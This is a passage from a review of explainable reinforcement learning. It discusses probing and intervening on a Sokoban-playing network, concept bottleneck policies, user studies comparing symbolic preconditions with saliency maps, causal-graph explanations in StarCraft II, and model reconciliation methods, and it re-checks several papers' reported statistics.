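The probe for the next box predicts well, but intervening on the network with it has almost no effect. Judging by the F1 scores alone, one would have concluded that the network uses all of these concepts. The best-case measure counts an intervention as successful if it can produce any alternative direction that avoids an obvious dead end. Interventions often failed to make the network push a box into a position from which the box could never reach a target.

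A weak effect can also mean that the researchers changed the wrong thing. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's 96 channels by hand (32 in each of three layers) and found that many could be read without a probe. A high value in a "right" channel at some square meant that the agent or a box would move right from there. Changing the channels for the agent's direction worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The probes had put weight on channels that correlated with the plan without causing it. The test also didn't account for the fact that the agent's direction only matters when the agent isn't pushing a box.

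To check their labels, the researchers erased what the channels remembered from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that seemed to hold the plan reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels erased.

They could then follow how the network builds its plan. Some of its weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

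This process account only partly agrees with the symbolic one. The negative values at walls work roughly like a precondition such as "no wall ahead", so an explanation that mentions the wall would describe both the game and the agent. Every step in the game also carries a small penalty, so a cost explanation would correctly tell the user that the rejected route was longer, but the channels don't represent route length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths, which would surprise a user who believed it was comparing costs.

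Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search from both ends that evaluates and revises its plans. The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it didn't search explicitly. The later study found competition between paths, but with a built-in bias towards certain directions.

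These results took extensive manual work on a network with about 1.3 million parameters, so they don't offer a way to answer a user's question immediately, but they do show what evidence of use looks like. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language models playing games with one another, adds that researchers should let the game continue after an intervention. A changed action alters what follows, so a test of a single output can miss the consequences. Bush and colleagues met this standard by requiring the agent to finish the level.

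### Making the policy decide through concepts

Engineers can avoid much of this detective work with the concept bottleneck design described earlier, in which the agent decides from its predicted concepts alone. Raman and colleagues, who cite earlier versions for reinforcement learning by Zabounidis and colleagues (2023) and Delfosse and colleagues (2024), write it as a concept predictor g followed by a policy π:

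action = π(g(s))

Because the policy sees only the predicted concepts, it treats any two states with the same predicted concepts the same way. Ten true-or-false concepts give only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so a program can feed every list to the policy and record what it does. The program can also flip "skull on the left" and check whether the action changes. This check matters because the design doesn't guarantee that the policy uses every concept, and it could ignore the skull entirely.

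Raman and colleagues use four positions in a ring to show how a limited vocabulary can lower an agent's score. Positions 1 and 3 give one point per step, the other two give none, and the agent can stay or move to a neighbour. If the agent can detect only whether its position is even, it can stay on 1 and 3 and move away from 2 and 4, which earns 9.5 points on average. If it can detect only whether its position is divisible by 3, it can't distinguish 1, 2 and 4, so it leaves position 1 when it should stay and earns 9.1.

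The loss can be small when the concepts are well chosen. LICORICE and the agents built by Lin and colleagues, both described earlier, performed about as well as ordinary agents. But their designers knew the games well enough to choose suitable features. When nobody can list the features that matter, the designers must either accept a worse agent or give it information that the named concepts don't cover.

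The policy can also receive information that the concepts don't express. Suppose the predictor outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. It might output 0.97 for a skull in a red room and 0.91 for a skull in a blue one. Both mean "there is a skull", but the policy can learn to jump only above 0.95 and so react to the colour of the room. The user then sees the agent act differently in the two rooms even though the concept is the same. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 before the policy receives them prevents this.

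Rounding doesn't help if training changes what the concepts mean. When the predictor and the policy learn together, the reward can push the predictor to output "on a ladder" in some red rooms because this helps the policy. The meaning of "left of ladder" shifted similarly in the GRAIL agents. The freezing step in LICORICE prevents this while the policy trains. If designers add a path for unnamed features to recover lost performance, the policy can ignore the concepts altogether.

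The colour problem can persist without any of these leaks. If all the training examples of skulls come from red rooms, the predictor may learn to output "skull on the left" whenever the room is red. The policy then jumps because of the concept, as its designers promised, but the concept is false. The user can at least see this mistake, because the system reports a skull in an empty red room. Raman and colleagues point out that a person can correct a wrong concept while the agent is running and so change its action.

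A concept-based policy doesn't show what would have happened to Joe if he had walked, so the program still needs the sampled precondition. But if the explanation and the policy share the same concepts, the program can set "skull on the left" to "no" before it answers and check whether the agent still jumps. If the agent does, the program should present the precondition as a fact about the game, not as the agent's reason.

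## What studies with users have found

Only studies with people can show whether users mistake a fact about the game for the agent's reason, but researchers have mostly asked people which explanation they like or tested whether they play a game better after reading one. Neither result shows whether people can predict what a particular agent will do. In the SySLLM study, for example, most people preferred the written summaries but didn't recognise the agent significantly better with them.

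### Which explanation people prefer

Sreedharan and colleagues tested which explanations people preferred, using the foils from their own experiments. Each participant saw about five concepts, a plan, a foil and two explanations in random order. One explanation gave the missing precondition or the cost bounds that the search had found. The other was a bare statement of what went wrong. For a foil that failed, it consisted of the state and a note that the action didn't work there. For a foil that cost too much, it listed the exact cost of every step. Participants chose the explanation they found more useful and rated its completeness from 1 to 5.

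The bare statements were much shorter, so the study tested whether people would find the symbolic details superfluous. The paper gives two different counts for costs:

| Type of foil | Chose the symbolic explanation | Exact two-sided p-value | p-value in the paper | Mean completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | 19 of 20 | 0.00004 | 0.00000001 | 3.47 |
| costs too much (main table) | 16 of 20 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 3.21 |
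| costs too much (appendix) | 14 of 20 | 0.115 | none | 3.21 |

The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if everyone had chosen by flipping a coin. For 19 out of 20, it is 2 × (20 + 1) / 2²⁰, or about 0.00004. The paper's p-values match none of the three counts, though the preference is still very clear. Its p-value for failures is smaller than the lowest a binomial test on 20 people can produce, which is 2 / 2²⁰, or about 0.000002, for a unanimous choice.

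For costs, the conclusion depends on whether 16 or 14 of the 20 participants chose the symbolic explanation. Sixteen would be significant at the usual 5% level, and 14 would not. The completeness ratings suggest that 14 is correct. Participants rated only the explanation they had chosen, and the appendix gives a mean of 3.214 for the symbolic one. Ratings totaling 45 from 14 participants would give that mean, but no whole-number total from 16 or 20 participants would. With 14 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who prefer the symbolic explanation runs from about 46% to 88%, so there may be no overall preference.

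The cost explanation was also compared with a stronger alternative. A list of exact costs already shows which steps had high costs, while the symbolic version described each action as "costing at least" some amount, even though that amount was the exact cost. The failure explanation was compared with a bare statement that gave no reason for the failure, so the 19 out of 20 result shows that people prefer a reason to no reason.

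The study doesn't show that participants can recognise the right reason. If the second option had been "moving left failed because Joe doesn't have the key", some participants might have chosen it, since it has the same form as the correct explanation. This is worth testing because the search can return a false precondition with high confidence.

Participants rated the explanations' completeness only slightly above the middle of the scale. Few said what was missing, but those who did generally wanted to know more about the model, such as which actions would have worked in the state where the foil failed. Giving only one missing precondition keeps the explanation short but doesn't tell users which actions would have worked.

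### Learning a game from explanations

A second experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether explanations help people learn. Students played the version of Sokoban in which the player can push the box only when a switch is on. Whenever a player tried an action that didn't work, the game showed an explanation and sent the player back to the start. The explanation was the missing precondition for one group and a saliency map for the other. The researchers asked everyone to finish within three minutes and offered bonuses for the fastest times.

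They collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who didn't report that they had looked at the explanation. The remaining players had these average results:

| | Missing precondition | Saliency map | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 23 | 25 | |
| Time to finish | 43.8 seconds | 134.2 seconds | 0.021 |
| Steps to finish | 35.9 | 52.6 | 0.038 |

The players with saliency maps took about three times as long as the other group but only about one and a half times as many steps. They spent 2.5 seconds on each step, compared with the other group's 1.2. They probably spent some of the extra time working out what the maps meant.

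A few very slow players may also account for much of the difference in time. The paper gives what it describes as a 95% confidence margin of ±61.7 seconds for the saliency group. For 25 players, that implies a standard deviation of about 150 seconds. If everyone had stopped at the three-minute limit, a group with a mean of 134 seconds could have a standard deviation of at most about 80 seconds. Unless the margin means something else, some players must have gone well past the limit. Median times would show how long a typical player took.

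The two explanations in the experiment differed in several ways at once. One was a sentence that stated a rule, and the other was an image that only highlighted an area. The highlighted area always included the switch, but it couldn't show whether the switch had to be on or off. The switch was also the only unusual requirement for pushing, so a single sentence told the player the main thing they had to discover.

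To separate these effects, researchers could show a third group a picture with only the switch circled, and a fourth group the sentence "look at the switch". If the fourth group did as well as the players who read the full precondition, the symbolic rule would add little beyond drawing attention to the switch. Researchers could also include a group with no explanation to learn whether the saliency maps helped slightly, did nothing or slowed people down.

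The preparation may also have favoured the symbolic explanation. Everyone took the concept quiz before playing, but only one group then received explanations that used concepts. Nobody taught the other group to read a saliency map. The participants were students, and 23 of the original 60 already knew something about AI, so people with less technical experience might need more help with either format.

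Finally, the precondition described a rule of the game, whereas the saliency map described a reinforcement-learning agent that the researchers had trained on the game. The map showed which parts of the screen affected the agent's estimate of how well it was doing, and the researchers told players that an AI agent would focus on these parts. A player who has just failed to push a box wants to know about the box, so the map was at a disadvantage even if it described the agent perfectly.

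### The evidence against saliency maps

Other researchers have tested whether saliency maps actually describe the agent. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how people had used these maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents and found that many of the explanations were subjective and unfalsifiable. In *Breakout*, for example, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and a good player opens a tunnel so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall. If the map highlights the tunnel, an observer may conclude that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels.

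Atrey and colleagues tested claims about what an agent looks for by using versions of Atari games in which they could change one part of the state and keep the rest the same. If the agent looks for tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves to the other side of the wall. It didn't do so consistently, which suggests that the highlight depended on the location as well as the tunnel.

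In *Amidar*, another Atari game, the saliency maps highlighted the score display. When the researchers changed the displayed score, the changes in the maps correlated little with changes in the agent's reward. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent, which then have to be tested by experiment.

These results support the Sokoban study less directly than they seem to, because Atrey and colleagues tested whether the maps are faithful to the agent, while the Sokoban study tested whether they help a person play. A player might not learn from even a perfectly faithful map that they need to turn on the switch. The explanation "the switch must be on" would help the player just as much if the agent had never learned it.

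### Learning from an expert agent's moves

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) used a stronger design for measuring learning. The study had people play before and after seeing explanations, and included a group that got none. The games were Connect 4 and Lunar Lander.

Das and colleagues' system attaches a sentence to each of an expert agent's moves, such as "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win". They count something as a concept only if it bears on the goal. "Skull on the left" would not qualify, because it describes a state without relating it to the goal.

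To choose a sentence, the system converts both moves and sentences into lists of numbers. In training, it adjusts these lists to reduce the loss:

(d − y)²

The training loss depends on the distance between a move and a sentence, and on whether they match. At a distance of 0.3, the loss is 0.09 for a matching pair and 0.49 for a mismatched pair. Training therefore moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs further apart. When the agent makes a move, the system picks the nearest sentence. It picked the right one about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander.

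Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They played two practice games and then three scored games. Next, they watched an expert agent play, with one type of explanation or none, before playing three more scored games. The researchers compared how much each group improved.

A study using Connect 4 had 75 participants in five groups. Those who saw the system's sentences improved significantly more than those who saw no information, only the agent's next move, or that move with its estimated value. They did about as well as a fifth group whose sentences were always correct, so the system's occasional wrong sentences did no obvious harm.

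In Lunar Lander, 105 people took part in seven groups, and the full explanations were much less useful. The agent acts many times a second, and almost every action moves the lander closer to the centre, slows it down and reduces its tilt. Das and colleagues tried two ways of shortening the explanations. One left out concepts that weren't urgent, such as the lander's horizontal position when it was already close to the centre. The other combined a series of similar steps into one instruction, such as "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". The researchers report a significant benefit only for the group that received both changes:

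| Comparison group | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander, shortened both ways |
|---|---|---|
| no information | t = 3.08, p < 0.05 | t = 3.15, p < 0.05 |
| next move only | t = 3.25, p < 0.05 | t = 3.35, p < 0.05 |
| next move and its value | t = 4.03, p < 0.01 | t = 3.59, p < 0.01 |
| full concept explanations | – | t = 3.19, p < 0.05 |

If all the groups had 15 people, the advantage over no information was more than one standard deviation in both games (3.08 × √(2/15) ≈ 1.1 for Connect 4). This effect is large, but the scoring may exaggerate it. A player's score was the average reward per move, and the reward function gave points for the same concepts the explanations mentioned. Someone who had read that making three in a row is good could raise this score by making more threes without winning more games. The share of games won would be a more independent measure.

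The value condition in Das and colleagues' experiment gives numbers without naming a concept that explains them. Das and colleagues consider it similar to the cost explanations of Sreedharan and colleagues, but it is more like the bare list of costs from the preference study. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these sentences are better than abstract cost functions.

Preconditions are poorly suited to tasks like Connect 4. A player can drop a piece into any column that isn't full, so a terrible move can usually be played and is penalized no more than a good one. The harm comes later, when the opponent wins.

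The study also measured only how well people learned the game. The researchers used rules about the board to match sentences to moves in the training data. Two agents that make the same move in the same position therefore get the same sentence, even if one detected a threat and the other always plays that column.

### Predicting what an agent can do

Verma and colleagues tested whether people could use the capability descriptions from their Zelda-like game. They recruited 108 people on Mechanical Turk and explained the rules to all of them. One group then read descriptions of six capabilities, and the other read what each keystroke does. In five questions, participants saw a starting state and an end state and chose the sequence of capabilities or keystrokes that would lead from one to the other.

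The researchers analysed 43 responses from the capability group and 41 from the keystroke group, after discarding those from people who failed an attention check. (The paper reports discarding 23 responses, but these group sizes imply 24.) The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and gave more correct answers, though the paper reports significance tests only for the times.

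Some of this advantage comes from the length of the answers. In the paper's sample question, the options for the keystroke group are sequences of a dozen or more keys, and the reader has to track which way Link is facing. The same route might need only a few capabilities, such as "go next to Ganon" and "defeat Ganon". The result shows that larger steps are easier to plan with, which is a good reason to describe capabilities. But a handwritten list of such steps might have worked just as well, and the study had no group that was given one.

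The participants may also not have needed the detailed preconditions and effects. After reading each description, they chose a short phrase to summarise it, and the survey used that phrase from then on. Someone who had chosen "Defeat Ganon" could answer the later questions using only that phrase and the rules of the game.

The summaries are better evidence that people understood the descriptions. All 43 people in the capability group chose the right phrase for four of the six capabilities. For the fifth, 91% correctly chose "go next to door" and the rest chose "go next to wall". For the sixth, 84% correctly chose "pick key" and the rest chose "break key". Choosing from eight phrases was easier than explaining the capability in their own words.

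The questions asked which sequence Link could take, so they didn't test whether explanations help people predict what the agent will do. Researchers could test this with the two agents from the red and blue rooms by showing participants the missing precondition and asking what each agent will do in a blue room with a skull. Because the explanation is the same for both agents, most people would probably expect both to jump and would be wrong about the one that reacts to colour.

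### Finding an agent's faults

The debugging study by Amitai and colleagues comes closer to testing what people understand about an agent. Participants with some knowledge of AI looked for faulty behaviour in neural-network agents trained by reinforcement learning. They used ASQ-IT, which finds video clips that match a user's query, and did better than people who saw a fixed summary of the agent's policy. The researchers observed the ASQ-IT users forming ideas about the agent, checking these against new clips and rejecting some.

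ASQ-IT lets users search for clips of an agent using symbolic concepts, then work out an explanation themselves. This result therefore supports using concepts in queries, which is different from using them to state preconditions in an explanation. For example, a user who suspects that an agent reacts to colour could search for clips from blue rooms, if the query form includes colour and the library has such clips.

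Another study by Amitai and colleagues found that non-experts could understand and write these queries, but only after the researchers had redesigned the form several times. In early trials, people described the behaviour they wanted in their own words. Many of their requests, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log," were too ambiguous for a program. The researchers then taught people a template, and finally replaced it with menus of concepts that an expert had defined.

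This suggests that getting a usable vocabulary from one user may be harder than it appears from the Sokoban survey, where the researchers tidied up the students' suggestions and wrote the definitions themselves. Someone would have to do the same work for a new user. None of these studies measured how well an explanation works when the system uses the user's own definitions unedited.

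## Which explanation methods from planning carry over

Besides refuting a user's foil, planning programs can explain what each step of a plan is for, prove that a goal is out of reach, and correct a user's false beliefs about the task. Sreedharan and Kambhampati argue that many of these methods would work for learned agents once a program has translated the task into a language like PDDL. How much the program has to translate depends on the explanation. To refute one foil, it needs only one missing precondition or a few cost bounds.

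### What each step is for

A user watching the robot in the hall may ask why it picks up the key. A planner can generate an explanation from causal links, each of which connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action that requires it. "Take key" adds "holding key", which "unlock door" requires, and "unlock door" adds "door open", which "enter office" requires. Baier and colleagues note that planning researchers have widely used causal links to justify individual actions.

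To find these links for a learned agent, a program needs each action's effects as well as its preconditions. It can run the concept classifiers before and after each step, but the action may not have caused every change. If the skull moves away while Joe climbs a ladder, "no skull on the left" becomes true, but not because Joe climbed. The program can check this by returning to the same state and doing nothing. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing the user which concepts hold at each step of the plan, but they report no test of this, and such a list would not separate effects from coincidences.

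In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) supplied the links by hand for an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. They drew a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which others, and labelled each arrow with the action responsible. For example, building a supply depot affects the number of depots, which affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.

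The program then learned the strength of each influence by fitting an equation F(X, A) to transitions saved during training, with one equation for each variable X and action A that affects it. To explain an action, it follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports only the first and last links.

For a "why not?" question, the program compares two chains. In one example, the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model would choose barracks if the agent had three. The program answers that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying units and buildings. This answer would tell the user more if it included the two numbers, as in "you have one and need three".

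Madumal and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the agent's next action, which few of the user studies described earlier did. The 120 participants watched agents play StarCraft II. Those given causal explanations predicted better and were more satisfied than those given the baseline explanations, but the effect on trust was not statistically significant.

The researchers had a program make the same kind of prediction in StarCraft II and five standard benchmark tasks. It used the equations to estimate how much each action would change its variable, then predicted that the agent would choose the action with the largest change. This rule assumes the agent prefers large changes, so it would fail for an agent that prefers small, safe steps, even if every equation described the game correctly.

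Drawing the graph takes expert knowledge. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), again uses hand-made graphs and acknowledges that making them by hand may become infeasible in larger domains. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph's links too. In its StarCraft II test, the agent had to build marines. The learned graph showed that supply depots let the agent build barracks and provide the supplies marines need, which explains why the agent built depots.

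People still had to choose the variables. The game has hundreds, too many for the program to search for causal links between them, so the researchers kept six: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and time. Six variables have 6 × 6 = 36 possible links from one step to the next, while 200 would have 40,000.

The learned graph also lacked a link from workers to money, although players earn money through workers in this game. The paper attributes this to the agent not having tried building more workers often enough to reveal the connection. A hand-made graph would probably have included the link and been right about the game. But the agent learned its policy with the same causal model, so the missing link may help explain the agent's behavior. If its model doesn't connect workers with money, it has no reason to build more workers to earn money.

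*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a learned model to rank variables by how strongly they affect the next state. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, these rankings varied 82% less on average than random ones. This is weak evidence that the rankings are correct, because a program that always gave the same wrong ranking wouldn't vary at all.

### Claims about every possible plan

Suppose there is no key and the robot can't break the door, and the user asks why the robot never enters the office. A planner with the full list of actions can prove that no plan exists, because entering requires "door open" and no action adds that fact. Proving that a goal is impossible requires knowing what every action does in every state the robot could reach, whereas a program can refute a foil just by running one plan that fails.

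Local samples can't establish this. Suppose the door opens only after a particular sequence of ten actions, with eight to choose from at each step. A random ten-step walk finds the sequence about once in a billion tries (8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion), so a million walks would almost certainly miss it. The samples would then look the same as if the door could never open.

A symbolic model learned from those samples doesn't solve the problem, because a false precondition may make it rule out a plan that works. To prove that no plan exists, we need a model whose mistakes only make it too permissive. The optimistic action models mentioned earlier are designed this way, allowing everything the observations haven't ruled out. If such a model has no plan, then no plan exists, provided the vocabulary is complete and the observations are correct. But after a few hundred samples around one plan, an optimistic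 model still allows so much that it will rarely prove that no plan exists.

Goal conflicts raise the same difficulty. A user may ask why a robot can't deliver a parcel and also finish with a half-full battery. One plan that does both would prove that the goals are compatible, but no number of failed plans proves that they conflict. Plan costs don't help much either. If the best plan the agent has found for both goals costs 60 and the budget is 50, a plan within the budget may still exist. To rule that out, the program needs a lower bound on the cost of every plan that achieves both goals, and bounds estimated from local samples may be too high elsewhere.

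A small simulator is an exception, because the program can try every action in every state. A Sokoban board with 25 free squares, one box and one switch has at most 25 × 24 × 2 = 1,200 states. Trying eight actions in each takes at most 9,600 attempts, after which the program can prove that a goal is unreachable. In a larger task, the program should make a weaker claim, such as "the agent found no plan within its search limit".

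### Correcting the user's picture of the task

Some users find a plan strange because they are wrong about the task. Model reconciliation, a method from explainable planning, corrects only the beliefs that make the plan look wrong. If a user wrongly believes that the office door is unlocked and that the walls are blue, the method corrects only the first belief, because it makes picking up the key seem pointless. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the original method assumed that the system knew the user's mental model. The system searched the differences between that model and its own for a set of corrections that would make the user agree with the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues describe their answers to foils as a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model is empty.

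With a learned agent, neither model is available in a readable form. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) replaced the user's model but not the agent's. In its main example, a warehouse robot with a full battery detours to a station that charges batteries and also inspects fragile boxes. The robot is carrying a fragile box, but a new employee who doesn't know about the inspections finds the detour puzzling.

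The researchers wrote seven messages about the task, such as "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1". They then trained a labelling model L to predict whether a user who had read a set of messages M would expect a given step. L outputs 1 for an expected step and 0 for a surprising one. The system chooses the messages that minimise:

cost(M) + α × Σ (1 − L(step, M))

The sum counts the surprising steps, and α is the weight on each one. Suppose each message adds 1 to the total and α = 3. Without messages, the detour is the only surprising step, so the total is 3. Sending the message about inspections removes that surprise and lowers the total to 1. Adding "the box is fragile" raises the total to 2 and doesn't help if the user can work that out.

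The labelling model learned this from people. Forty-five Mechanical Turk workers watched eight runs of the robot, received messages in random order and marked the steps that seemed inexplicable. The researchers dropped seven who had found nothing strange in the first run and trained a decision tree on the other 38 workers' answers. The tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. It predicted that the inspection message alone would be enough.

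That score should be compared with a baseline. Most of the robot's steps were probably ordinary movements, and if 90% of the steps looked normal, a program that always predicted "expected" would score 0.90. The paper doesn't report what share looked normal. The study also tested whether a program could predict people's reactions, not whether the messages it chose improved their understanding.

A more basic problem is that the objective rewards messages that keep the user from being surprised, whether or not they are true. Sreedharan and colleagues point this out and note the method's "troubling similarities" to the mechanisms for generating lies. For an agent with an unreadable model, the system would therefore have to check separately that each message is true. It could use preconditions and cost bounds found by sampling as its messages, and state its confidence in each.

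### Users with different misunderstandings

The warehouse system assumes that all users start with similar beliefs. In *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021), the system discovers several types of user and identifies which type the current user is. In the paper's rescue task, one type of supervisor wrongly thinks that refuelling is unnecessary and that puddles can break the robot. Another type has false beliefs about first-aid kits and fences.

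1. The system asks a group of observers which steps they would expect after reading different sets of messages.
2. For each observer, it finds the smallest set of messages that would make all the steps they saw seem reasonable.
3. It groups observers who need similar messages. To choose the number of groups, it counts how often members of one group give different answers to the same question, and stops adding groups when this number no longer falls much.
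4. It trains a labelling model for each group.
5. When a new user labels the robot's steps, it updates the probability that the user belongs to each group.

Suppose the new user is equally likely to be either of the supervisors above. The robot drives through a puddle, and the user marks this as unexpected. If the labelling models give that answer a probability of 0.98 for the first type and 0.02 for the second, the probability of the first type rises from 0.5 to 0.98. If a step puzzles only one type of user, the system can also show it without a message and infer the user's type from the reaction.

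To plan this conversation, Soni and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions when part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's type. They compared approximate solutions with an ideal system that knows the type in advance. With messages and surprising steps each costing 1, the results in two simulated tasks were:

| | Four rooms | Disaster rescue |
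|---|---|---|
| Cost if the type is known | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| Extra cost, assuming the type will be clear after the next step | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Extra cost, looking two steps ahead | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Extra cost, using one labelling model for everyone | 7.40 | 12.06 |

The system identified the right groups in every setting but one, where it merged two types because none of the steps shown to them conflicted with their beliefs.

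In a study with 40 people, the researchers compared personalised explanations with ones designed to satisfy all five types of user at once:

| | For all types | Personalised | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 120.5 seconds | 100.9 seconds | 0.04 |
| Steps still unexplained at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

The explanations for all types left more steps unexplained, even though they should have covered everything. People may have lost track of the relevant facts among the others. All three measures favour personalisation, but the evidence is modest. None of the p-values is below 0.017, the threshold under a strict correction for running three tests. The researchers also assigned each participant one of the five sets of false beliefs, which the system already knew. Real users may not fall into such clear groups.

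### Changing the world until the agent behaves as expected

Both systems worked with robots whose models the researchers knew. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu et al., 2022) applied a related idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its program changes the task and retrains the agent until the agent does what the user expected, and the change that achieves this serves as the explanation.

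In one example, a user expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes to a petrol station first. The program lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but the taxi still goes to the petrol station. The program then removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi again. This time the taxi heads for the passenger, so the program infers that the user didn't know about the fuel.

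The program can remove preconditions, ignore some of an action's effects, drop details from the state, or make an action with random results always produce the most likely one. It looks for the fewest changes that work, using a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that tries smaller sets of changes first. This takes a lot of computation because each combination may require training a new agent. The experiments allowed up to three changes at once. With 20 possible changes, that gives 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 combinations. Training took at least 600,000 episodes per environment, so trying every combination from scratch could take 810 million episodes.

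Finkelstein and colleagues therefore start from the agent's existing policy and first retrain it in the states that a change affects directly. They also test changes in groups. If removing all the walls makes no difference, the program doesn't try removing them one by one. They tested the method in 12 environments, including games of chance and two with several agents. The full search matched the user's expectations best, but in one domain it took more than seven times as long as the fastest version. Even in the worst single-agent domain, the fastest version produced agents that took the expected action in 84% of the states where the user had an expectation.

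The users in these tests were simulated planners with incomplete information, so the results don't show whether people would understand the explanations. The 84% also includes any states in which the agent already did what the user expected. The program needed a symbolic description of the task that it could edit. Seven environments came with one in PDDL, and for three others the program first learned the transition probabilities.

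Retraining shows which rules of the task led to the behaviour, but not which features the trained network reacts to. If skulls were harmless during training, neither an agent that reacts to skulls nor one that reacts to red rooms would have a reason to learn to jump.

Baier and colleagues concluded in 2026 that model reconciliation remains relevant to reinforcement learning but that very little work has brought it there.

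### Chance, hidden information and larger actions

Sreedharan and colleagues propose several ways to extend their search for preconditions and costs beyond the predictable games in their experiments, but they report no tests of these extensions.

The proposed extension to games of chance would change only how the program runs the foil, which may not be enough. Suppose Joe survives walking into a skull once in 100 tries. A single lucky move would make the strict search eliminate "no skull on the left". The probabilistic search might keep it, but only by treating the lucky move as a classifier error.

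Cost bounds have a similar weakness because they use the lowest cost. If attacking usually costs 500 but occasionally costs 1, the bound falls to 1 and no longer explains why the attack is a bad idea. The user needs an average cost or a probability of failure instead. Van der Waa and colleagues simulate a policy repeatedly to find its expected consequences, and QACE, described earlier, learns the probability of each outcome of a capability.

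Some facts aren't visible in the current state. A switch may be in another room, or a door may stay open only if the player has already visited a shrine. The sequence classifiers mentioned earlier could cover such facts. Once a program can track "the switch has been turned on", that concept can be an ordinary precondition for pushing a box. The program then has to store the history with every sample.

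Hidden information also changes what counts as a good explanation. Suppose Joe avoids a dark room that contains a skull he can't see. "There is a skull in the room" is true, but it can't be his reason. He may have stayed away because he didn't know whether the room was safe. An explanation that cites a missing precondition can't express this unless the vocabulary includes concepts about what the agent knows.

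The larger actions that users have in mind, such as "pick up the cup", need preconditions and costs too. If the agent has a separate controller for picking things up, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest running it from many states to find its preconditions and average cost. Otherwise, the program has to look for examples in recorded behaviour. These only cover situations where the agent chose to pick something up, so if it only ever did so with the lights on, "the lights are on" will look like a precondition. Capability discovery, described earlier, avoids this problem by asking the agent to reach chosen states, and it has actually been tested.

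### Robots and language-model agents

A physical robot can't return to a saved state thousands of times with almost no effort, as a game can. If a person needs 30 seconds to put the cups back after each attempt, 500 samples take more than four hours. Some attempts may also break the cup or the robot, and no two starting positions will be exactly the same.

A program could sample a simulator of the robot instead, but its explanations would then include the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated floor is never slippery, the program won't find that the robot needs a dry floor. Recordings of the real robot avoid this problem, but they rarely contain the user's foil, because a trained robot tends to avoid actions that fail. Baier and colleagues mention robotics methods that put a robot's experience into words or switch between explaining its task and its movements. A recording may be enough to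 describe what happened, but not to work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

The same problem affects language-model agents that use software to carry out tasks. If such an agent edits files in a copy of a computer system, a program can restore the copy and try another action. But the program can't take back an email or a purchase, or have a person answer the same message again as if for the first time. It would need to simulate those people and services realistically, and the explanation would be only as accurate as the simulation.

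The experiments by Sreedharan and colleagues, Soni and colleagues and Finkelstein and colleagues all took place in games or simulated tasks, so they don't show how well the methods would work under these conditions. The methods differ in how much they need and in what researchers have tried:

| Explanation | What a planner uses | Replacement for a learned agent | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
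| Why this foil fails or costs more | one precondition or a few costs | samples near the plan and the foil, plus concept classifiers | *Montezuma's Revenge* and Sokoban (Sreedharan and colleagues) |
| What a step is for | preconditions and effects | a causal graph, either hand-made or learned | StarCraft II, with a hand-made graph (Madumal and colleagues) and a learned one (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*) |
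| Why no plan exists, or why two goals conflict | every action in every reachable state | a complete search of a small simulator, or an optimistic model with enough data | not part of the foil method, whose local samples can't support such claims |
| What the user has misunderstood | the agent's model and the user's | a model of the user's reactions, plus checked facts about the agent | simulated robots with known models, and people (Sreedharan and colleagues; Soni and colleagues) |
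| Which rule of the task led to the behaviour | a model that a program can edit | a partly learned model and a retrained agent | 12 environments with simulated users (Finkelstein and colleagues) |
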